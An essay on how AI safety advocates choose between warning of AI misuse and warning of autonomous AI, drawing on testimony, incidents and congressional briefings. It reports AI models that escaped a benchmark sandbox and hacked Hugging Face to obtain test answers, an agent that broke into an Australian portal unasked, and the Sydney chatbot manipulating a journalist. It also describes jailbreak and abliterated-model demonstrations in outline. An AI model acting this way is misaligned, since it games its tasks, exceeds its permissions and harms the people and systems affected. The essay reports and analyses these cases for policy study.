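# Misuse or autonomous AI: how safety advocates choose which danger to present

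## Two ways to describe the danger from AI

AI safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and company staff who want governments and developers to guard against severe harm from artificial intelligence. They describe that harm in two main ways. Under the misuse framing, people use AI systems to do deliberate harm, such as when a terrorist gets help with a pathogen or a gang steals from a bank. Under the autonomous-AI framing, the systems themselves cause harm by pursuing their own goals against the wishes of their developers or users. Many advocates believe in both dangers, but they may have to choose one to present in an opinion piece or a ten-minute meeting with a legislator.

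The idea of framing comes from communication research. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the usual definition, which is that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality and its remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed US support for the other side. With AI, the parts of a frame that matter most are the cause, the culprit and the remedy.

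A frame can mislead without saying anything false, because it also works by leaving things out. Entman retold an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the sure option would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same option, 22 percent chose it. Entman used "salience" to mean making a piece of information stand out. Pollsters use the word for how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, and politicians watch that ranking.

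The autonomous-AI framing rests on the idea of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system is disposed to do and what its developers or users intend. Alignment is the work of making systems reliably do what people intend, whether or not those intentions are good. A tyrant could therefore use a perfectly aligned system as a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Progress against one danger can thus make the other worse, which makes it harder to treat the two as a single cause.

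Loss of control goes further than misalignment, because people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Writers disagree about how bad things must get before the phrase applies. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, it means that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it more broadly, to include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared these and other definitions and found no consensus. They proposed grades instead, from a "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily up to a "strict" loss of control that ends in human extinction. They also point out that a malfunction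 could lead to loss of control without any misalignment.

### One break-in, told twice

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to run code and operate other software with little supervision. In an imaginary case, an agent gets into a hospital's network over a weekend, finds a flaw in an old server, collects passwords and copies the records of 40,000 patients. On Monday the hospital has a log of several thousand commands but does not know why any of it happened.

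In the misuse version, the culprit is a criminal who paid for access to the agent, directed it to attack the hospital and planned to demand a ransom. Investigators want the account records, the typed instructions and the payment trail. They also want to know how much uplift the agent gave, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains by using an AI system. The developer shares some responsibility if the criminal needed the agent to break in, but AI is a minor part of the crime if the criminal could have done so anyway. The remedies are to arrest the criminal, ban the account and improve the safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and account checks, that stop users from getting dangerous help.

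Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Although the criminal let Claude make many decisions, including which data to take, Anthropic's response dealt with the person. The company banned the accounts, built a classifier to catch similar activity and passed technical indicators to the authorities.

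The same hospital log could also have followed an innocent request. In this version, a billing contractor asked the agent on Friday to compile figures on unpaid claims. The hospital's software denied the agent a table it needed, and the agent broke in without being asked to. Investigators would learn little from the contractor's instructions. They would need to know how the developer trained the system, what permissions the contractor gave it, and whether it breaks in again when they rerun the task. The sensible remedies are changes to training, narrower permissions, a monitor on the agent's actions, and someone with the power to halt it. Banning the contractor would achieve nothing, and a filter for dangerous requests would have let this one through because it was harmless.

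Australia had a mild case of the autonomous kind of danger in mid-2026, when an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a government portal for health spending statistics. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The agent reached no personal information. The government still looked for someone to hold responsible, although the incident involved no malicious person, and the prime minister announced that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

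The best illustration is a real break-in that two companies described five days apart. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had entered its infrastructure, stolen credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" who might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. It patched the flaws, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

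Then, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing on a benchmark. The models were in internal deployment, which means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to get from the test environment to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The commands in Hugging Face's log were the same as before, but they were now attributed to OpenAI's models instead of an unknown criminal. The remedies OpenAI listed were stronger alignment, tighter containment and closer monitoring of internal tests.

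The incident was not a pure case of autonomous AI. OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue advanced exploits and had reduced their tendency to refuse, though it had not asked them to hack Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises whoever runs the target network to take the same precautions whether the attacker is a person using AI or an AI acting on its own. It recommends giving each account as little access as possible, letting credentials expire quickly, and watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast human.

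### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, many writers on AI risk sorted harms into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, kept both categories and argued for a third, structural risk. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. An accident means that a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that both categories draw attention to the "last step in a causal chain", so policy focuses on restricting access and punishing offenders, or on making engineers more careful and systems more robust. Structural risk comes from earlier causes, the incentives and competition that push people towards risky choices.

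Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineering alone would not have removed the pressure that produced this accident. The railways of 1914 are a purer case, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed. Some historians hold that the railways' interlocking timetables nonetheless forced Europe's governments into all-or-nothing mobilization.

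The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a similar three-way division, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, with fabricated facts and flawed code, which is odd because some scientists rank loss of control with nuclear war. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, by splitting the old accident heading into mistakes and misalignment. An agent makes a mistake if, for example, it overloads a power line because it has no information about overdue maintenance. Misalignment covers harm that a system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent, though they acknowledge that they use "knowingly" very broadly. Misuse and misalignment then differ in "which actor has bad intent", the user or the system. In their approach,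 the developer restricts access to dangerous capabilities to counter misuse, and improves training and oversight to counter misalignment. It also treats the model like an untrusted insider in case the training fails.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that the word "accident" makes an obvious risk that people neglected sound like bad luck, and so excuses the developers. Several readers replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time.

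A bigger difficulty is that the categories overlap. Suppose someone releases an agent with orders to spread and do damage, then finds within a day that no command will stop it. The release was misuse, but the situation is now also a loss of control, and arresting the culprit will not end it. Or suppose a would-be dictator builds a powerful system to seize a country, and the system does not obey. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Krueger's post, would call that an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes do not affect what the system does.

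The danger is even harder to classify when a state relies on a system it does not understand. Suppose a defense ministry hands part of its air defense to software its own officers cannot explain, and the software fires on an airliner. No enemy misused the software and nobody wanted the result, but the ministry bought it because a rival had something similar. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

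In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. Once AI systems are agents, he argues, misusing one mostly means telling it to go and do something, and what follows looks the same as misalignment "except for the very first bit". He would speak instead of "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. This is fairly persuasive on the technical side, since a company needs much of the same machinery to monitor for hostile users as for wayward agents. The term is less helpful when talking to legislators, who will want to know who is in the coalition.

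### A warning with no mechanism

For a while advocates could put off choosing between the two descriptions. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement on AI risk. The many signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). As DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted, the statement was a single sentence. In it, the signatories called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should with other dangers to whole societies, "such as pandemics and nuclear war". A preamble more than twice as long explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

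The sentence leaves unclear whether people would use AI to kill everyone or AI systems would do it unasked. Its comparisons do not settle the question, because governments launch nuclear weapons on purpose, while most pandemics start without anyone intending them. Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that when a news outlet asked for more detail, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote of "numerous pathways" and included AI-made bioweapons among them. The vagueness was useful because people could sign whether they feared terrorists or the AI systems themselves. The center hoped to move extinction risk into the range of acceptable discussion, as it explained in *Statement on AI Extinction*.

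A law cannot be that vague, because it has to require somebody to prevent something in particular. Evidence for the two dangers accumulated at different speeds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the end of 2025 criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations, and several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but their evidence stopped before December 2025. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia came the following summer. People regained control both times, but advocates of the autonomous-AI framing could now cite real incidents as well as thought experiments.

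### Believing in misuse, or choosing it

Some advocates lead with misuse because they think it is the larger danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two such writers, Friederich and Yum, who argue that aligned AI of superhuman ability would itself create severe risks. Friederich argues that a small group with a near-monopoly on it could hold far more power than any present technology gives. Advocates with nearer worries can point to recent attacks. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* described how suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to take over a university server. Advocates who lead with misuse for this reason are saying what they believe, though others may dispute their estimate of the risks.

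Other advocates worry more about autonomous AI but talk about misuse because listeners find it easier to accept. Steven Byrnes wrote in the discussion under Krueger's post that ordinary people tend to assume any talk of AI catastrophe must mean that someone caused it on purpose, since the alternative is "weird sci-fi stuff", and that they keep assuming this even after Byrnes has corrected them 25 times. Entman's account of framing predicts this: people can fail to notice or remember a point that doesn't fit their existing ideas, however much a speaker stresses it. Krueger openly chose a story partly for how people would receive it, though that story was structural risk, not misuse. Krueger wrote that even if pure accidents were likelier, the structural story was "more plausible to more people" and gave sufficient cause for concern.

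Most of the disagreement is over this tactical choice. An advocate who makes it is relying on spillover, where action on one danger also builds protection against another. The July break-in gives some idea of how likely that is. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had left them off to measure how well the models could hack.

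## The case for leading with misuse

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stressed misuse, above all the misuse of biology, before a US Senate subcommittee, though he also believed in the danger from autonomous AI. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) plainly stated the tactical argument for this choice to the senators he hoped to persuade. He granted that the long-term risks from autonomous systems "might sound like science fiction" and were hard to approach through policy because they were abstract and distant. He thought the best approach might be an indirect one, in which policymakers first dealt with nearer dangers "that serve as practice for them".

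### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Amodei sorted the risks by date. Bias and misinformation were already present. Within two or three years, he expected, AI might be good enough at science for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction. Systems autonomous enough to threaten humanity would come later. He told the senators he would focus on the misuse risk because it combined "imminence and severity", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

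Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that AI systems could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that, without guardrails, there was a "substantial risk" that systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing.

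Another witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, presented the danger of autonomous AI. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he asked how people could keep power forever over entities that would eventually become more powerful than they are. He quoted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage take control, and complained that people had largely ignored it. The third witness, Yoshua Bengio, said severe harm could come either from malicious people or from a system whose strategies did not match human values.

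Amodei's warning made the headlines. The Star ran a wire story titled *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), and Bloomberg ran another titled *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), although the first sentence of Bloomberg's story also mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence.

His proposals covered more than his warning did. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, with biology, hacking and radiological materials as the top priority. He said the same tests could also measure whether autonomous systems could escape control. He told the senators that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary. Senators who acted on his proposals only because they feared bioweapons would also have gained some protection against loss of control.

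### Why misuse is easier to explain

A legislator who hears about a terrorist using a chatbot already knows what terrorists want and which officials deal with them, so an advocate with ten minutes to speak can use them to explain what AI changes. An advocate who leads with autonomous AI has to use some of that time to establish that software can cause harm without a person directing it.

Russell's testimony shows how long the argument about autonomous AI can take. To warn senators that language models might be forming objectives of their own, he explained that developers train the models to imitate human writing, that people write in pursuit of goals, and that a model may therefore pick up goals too. He illustrated this with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. He then conceded that nobody could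 look inside such a model to find out what its goals were. A skeptical senator could reject any of these steps. The misuse argument has fewer steps, because it requires only that some people are malicious and that the model can help them, and it works just as well if the model has no goals.

Advocates also hope to avoid being laughed at. Russell told the senators in a footnote that *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* had misled people into worrying about machines' consciousness, when the real problem was their competence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study of how to mobilize the public, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such films do help people imagine a loss of control. But they think the films also leave audiences with the impression that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains rather than in serious debate.

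Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened by talking about people he had heard from in Connecticut and around the country. He said the science-fiction image of an autonomous device out of control "rivets their attention", and he went on to call for an agency that would invest in countermeasures against such scenarios. At least in that hearing, the association with science fiction did not stop the danger from being taken seriously, so fear of ridicule looks like a weaker reason for leading with misuse than the longer explanation that autonomous AI requires.

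Another advantage of leading with misuse is that researchers can measure uplift. Suppose they ask 200 novices to plan the same laboratory work, allowing half to use a chatbot and half only a search engine. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who used which. If 35 of the 100 chatbot users pass and 20 of the 100 search engine users do, the uplift on that task is 15 percentage points. Researchers can repeat the test on the next model, or with safeguards on, and a regulator can set a limit on uplift. It is much harder to estimate how likely a system is to turn against its developer in a situation that has not yet arisen.

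Finally, governments already employ people to deal with weapons and crime. Since 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security has funded NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, where two researchers have studied malicious uses of AI from the start (NCITE, 2026). In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill from Representative August Pfluger that would make the department assess each year how terrorists use generative AI. The following March, Pfluger asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to study the subject too (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism*, 2026). Neither step required a new agency, whereas Blumenthal thought he would have to create one to get the countermeasures he wanted against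 out-of-control systems.

### What the nuclear comparison adds

An advocate who compares AI to nuclear weapons reminds audiences of a weapon that has an owner and a target, and of what it did to two cities. The comparison suits the misuse framing particularly well because a bomb cannot act on its own, so someone has to decide to use it. Listeners then think about who that might be and how to stop them.

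The usual example of what such memories can do is *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that have raised the salience of an issue and mobilized the public. But they also argue that messages about extinction fail, and nuclear war threatens everyone. They address this difficulty in a footnote, where they point out that people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. In 1983, millions of people had lived through the Second World War and its firebombed cities, and schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No one had experienced a full nuclear war, but viewers could recognize what the film showed as a worse form of what they already knew.

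This is plausible, though Trippenbach and colleagues did not test it, and a film can succeed for other reasons. If they are right, an advocate should ask what AI danger today's audiences can connect to something they have lived through. AI has not destroyed a city, either through misuse or by acting autonomously, but advocates who warn of misuse can at least draw on other disasters. Most adults remember a pandemic, and many remember September 11. NCITE's second demonstration for Congress, in September 2026, was part of an event called "25 Years Later", held ten days before the anniversary of the attacks. Advocates can also simulate a disaster. Hayley Severance of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes how her organization took senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference through a fictional catastrophe involving AI and the life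 sciences, with simulated newscasts to make it feel real.

But people remember the disease or the hijacked planes in these cases, not AI's contribution, so the advocate still has to explain why a chatbot makes the old danger worse. *The Day After* was about the bomb itself, whereas AI only assists the attacker in a bioterrorism story. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves recommend talking about jobs and children, not weapons.

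Advocates who warn about autonomous AI also use the nuclear comparison. Russell told the senators that in 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, gave a speech dismissing the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to argue that people should prepare for superhuman AI before they are sure it is coming, and his argument works without a weapon's owner or target.

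### What House members saw in April 2026

On April 22, 2026, NCITE researchers gave House members a closed-door demonstration of "jailbroken" AI, meaning models without working safeguards. In some, which the researchers call "abliterated", someone has disabled the mechanism that makes a model refuse. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes NCITE's central comparison, in which users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington that would harm as many people as possible. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

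Members also tried the models themselves. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, including the best places to do it. Because the answer described a threat to people in his own position, it is a clear example of the self-reference effect. Gabe Evans said afterwards that models without safeguards had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The committee's cyber chair, Andy Ogles, was struck by how easily anyone could obtain the tools, and said that Congress was "light years behind".

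In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed the committee's staff on their new models for hacking and cyber defense. The briefings were classified, so the public knows little beyond what an aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). The companies discussed what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos Preview model from general release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws.

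Mythos had already worried members at a House roundtable on April 16. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to a news report reposted as Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Crane's question doesn't specify whether people or AI would cause the destruction. Advocates who use misuse to introduce broader risks would still welcome it, because a model's hacking ability had helped start a conversation about a much larger danger.

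The April demonstration impressed members enough that they invited NCITE back on September 1 to show the models to all of Congress. There, a staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and then typed, "Should I do this?" The chatbot said yes. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at Homeland Security, said nothing could replace a member of Congress typing in the attack and seeing what came out.

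It is harder to say what the briefings changed. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order for classified testing of AI models and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most advanced ones. At a House hearing two days later, Democrats called the voluntary approach dangerously insufficient, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. In July members of the House Homeland Security Committee took part in a war game about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. These events fit the concerns members voiced in April, but Pfluger's terrorism bill had passed the House months before, and members would have had to pay attention to Mythos anyway. Advocates who lead with autonomous AI can also point to a quick response. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that two representatives, one from each party, had a shutdown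 bill ready within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

### Sooner and better evidenced

Many people lead with misuse because they think it will do serious harm first and that the evidence for it is better. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, is one example. She said in November 2026 that the threat to public safety is "no longer theoretical" and that a major attack planned with AI will eventually happen unless Congress acts. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one of her first hearings will be on AI risks.

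She was responding to a GAO investigation she had requested. It began in December 2025, before the April briefings. NCITE had shown what people could do with models without safeguards, while GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* covered four of the most popular products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users and asked for help with attacks. Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them every time with common techniques. Two platforms produced plans for a car bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain.

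One of the plans put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester who lied about the purpose of a request could extract harmful content.

The evidence for the sincere case is fairly strong. Criminals have already used AI to steal from and extort real organizations, whereas people quickly regained control after the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia. The claim that misuse will come sooner is now weaker. In 2023 Amodei could say that misuse was two or three years away and danger from autonomous systems was further off, but by the summer of 2026 both kinds of incident had happened. Anyone making the argument now has to forecast that misuse will cause a catastrophe first, which is harder to support.

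Amodei's forecast for biology was due to come true between July 2025 and July 2026. The safeguards that several developers have since added make his warning look reasonable, but they do not show that the models can fill in every missing step.

### How much does the AI add?

Skeptics reply that an AI can give a dangerous answer without providing uplift. GAO acknowledged that the information in its attack plans "wasn't new", but said the platforms assembled the plans in hours rather than weeks or months. That speed matters if lack of time is what holds attackers back. But GAO's summary doesn't mention a second team attempting the same task without AI, so the time saved is an estimate.

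The congressional demonstrations have the same gap, and a larger one. Members who see a model answer a question about nuclear bombs in a few seconds learn that it did not refuse, but not whether the answer was right or what a search engine would have found. The organizers also concealed the names of the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. In his 2023 testimony, Russell described an experiment in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to MIT students within an hour and advised them on how to make them, but he gave no results for students who worked without chatbots.

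*The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026), published in the AI security newsletter Control Plane the day after the April briefing, states the objection well. It points out that someone with instructions for a bomb still has to gather the materials and assemble it, and that an organized group refused by ChatGPT will find the information elsewhere. It also gives what is probably the best answer, which is that among many users, a few unstable people who would never have thought themselves capable of making a bomb may discover that they are. On this view, researchers should measure uplift among novices rather than experts.

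Even specialists find this difficult in biology. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, brought together experts from universities, industry and government. They identified obstacles to understanding and recognizing threats involving AI and biology, particularly deliberate misuse. An advocate who chooses misuse because it is measurable should therefore be prepared for careful trials to find little uplift. Legislators who had heard about imminent bioterrorism might then trust the next warning less, and the advocate would lose the credibility that the framing was supposed to bring.

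### Terrorists or governments

The misuser in most of these presentations is a terrorist, a criminal or a disturbed individual. Richard Ngo, who would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment, thinks these may be the wrong people to worry about. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* he points out that the worst biological weapons have probably come from militaries, and that changing who we worry about can reverse which policy makes sense. If the danger is a terrorist who downloads a model, it makes sense to restrict models that anyone can download. But a state will have capable AI even with those restrictions, which would mostly keep it from defenders, so someone who fears state weapons might want more open models.

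Misuse by governments is a serious problem for the claim that misuse has a familiar culprit. Refusal training and account bans do nothing to stop a government that trains its own model. Advocates would also be much less comfortable warning about misuse in Washington if the government misusing AI might be their listeners' own.

Defenders of the misuse framing can reply, in part, that states have had biological weapons programs without AI, and that other states can threaten to retaliate. Amodei's concern in 2023 was that AI would greatly widen the set of people able to mount an attack, including people whom nobody can deter. He also warned that rapid progress in science could shift the balance of power between nations, and he asked for strict security around AI companies' models so that nobody could steal them. Members of Congress are also willing to hear about foreign governments. In the month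 of the jailbreak demonstration, Garbarino's committee and the House committee on China opened a joint investigation into the security risks of Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

Ngo also suspects that Democrats worry more about misuse by small groups, and Republicans about misuse by large, centralized powers. The reactions in April don't fit that guess very well. Garbarino, Evans, Ogles and Pfluger, all Republicans, were alarmed by how easily one dangerous person could get hold of the tools.

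## The case for saying that AI itself may act against people

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that advocates who fear autonomous AI should say so, even to a legislator who would rather hear about terrorists. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and in 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares gives four reasons not to talk about job losses, data centers' water use or terrorists using chatbots instead of extinction. He argues that these substitutes sound dishonest and are probably unnecessary, because officials will listen to the real concern. He adds that the remedies for these problems would not stop superintelligence, and that there may be too little time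 to persuade people gradually. Soares urged other advocates to be equally frank in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), and many of them argued with him in the comments.

Their advice follows partly from the scale of the policy change they want. MIRI wants to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Its 2024 communications strategy said that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. An advocate who would be content with safety tests can accept everything Soares reports about officials and still prefer to talk about misuse.

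### Emphasis, omission and denial

Suppose an advocate privately puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next 15 years at 20 percent, and the chance of a plague made with AI's help at 3 percent. She has ten minutes with a senator. If she spends eight of them on the plague and then says that she worries even more about systems escaping control, she has chosen an emphasis. If she talks about the plague for all ten, she has left out her main worry. If the senator asks whether the talk of machines taking over is serious and she answers that it is mostly science fiction, she has stated a belief she does not hold.

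Few people would defend the third meeting or object to the first, so the argument is mostly about the second. Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, count it as a lie because they hold that people lie, whatever their intentions, whenever they hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others. They were attacking people who privately wanted to stop all progress toward human-level AI but publicly backed something milder. The same reasoning applies to misuse, because a senator who hears only about the plague will naturally conclude that the advocate fears the plague most.

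One reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay objected that most people don't use the word "lie" as the essay does, and that it is honest to campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20.

In a comment under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Eli Tyre drew a similar line between withholding a view and lying about it. He had talked to a number of people in AI policy jobs while helping to evaluate a grant. He thought most of those who cited bioweapons to argue for regulation believed in that danger, but were more concerned about an AI takeover and kept quiet about it because the bioweapons argument was easier to defend. He did not call this lying, since people in politics leave out much of what they think. He would call it lying if someone asked them directly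 about a takeover and they played down the risk. He guessed that many of them would do that, though he said he had no specific evidence.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, replied with an example. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND think tank, what risk artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would pose. Matheny said he didn't know and called it a really difficult question. He then recommended standards, outside tests and closer tracking of computing power. Habryka thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, though he was guessing at what those were. Another commenter thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie, which seems right, since plenty of well-informed people really don't know.

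An advocate can lead with misuse honestly, as Amodei did in 2023 when he told the senators why he was doing it. The tactical version that Tyre describes requires leaving out what else the advocate fears, and how badly this misleads people depends on what they have to decide. The omission matters little to a senator voting on whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But a senator deciding whether safety tests should cover loss of control as well as bioweapons needs to know about the other danger, and would probably feel cheated to learn later that the advocate thought it several times more likely.

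It is hard to tell how many advocates do this. MIRI says that many people at other organizations agree with it in private but express a weaker view in public. Some of the accused deny it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose silence Leahy and Alfour had called the loudest, replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views on the dangers of AI. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, wrote that the people Leahy and Alfour criticized probably did not hold the belief attributed to them, since many thought measures short of a pause could greatly reduce the risk. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, told Soares that the people he knew in AI legislation were quite happy to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous.

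Other advocates sincerely worry about both dangers but think bioweapons are more urgent. Soares suggests testing this by asking whether they would still say bioweapons should come first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bets that they would not, and that they have chosen the issue they think others will accept. Soares can't answer for these advocates, but they would do well to ask themselves the question.

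Advocates can also be frank without being as certain as Soares. One commenter who did not believe the book's title still agreed that people should present their actual views as sensible, without embarrassment. Another, who put the risk closer to 25 percent, could not honestly tell officials that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it might leave the world worse off. An honest advocate with that view has a more complicated message than Soares and may need more of the ten minutes to explain it.

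### When the audience finds out

An advocate who leaves out her main worry is relying on the senator's staff not to look her up. Many advocates have signed public statements about extinction, and they discuss their tactics on open forums, where anyone can read Tyre's description of people who talk about bioweapons while fearing something else. A staffer who reads it may wonder how sincere the advocate was about bioweapons, and may then doubt her colleagues too, including any who had been open from the start.

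Soares thinks the damage starts earlier. He writes that people who argue for a worry they consider secondary tend to sound slightly "off", and that listeners conclude they are either confused or hiding something. He also expects officials to lose patience with an advocate who talks only about bioweapons one year and says the next that everyone is going to die. Both effects are plausible, and he and Yudkowsky report having seen the approach backfire on various occasions. But Soares's examples are weak. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, now the vice president, said that it would entrench established technology companies. Soares takes these remarks as signs that politicians had missed the point about extinction and could tell that something was "fishy". In the words he quotes, though, neither man accuses advocates of hiding anything,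 and politicians who simply dislike regulation could have said the same.

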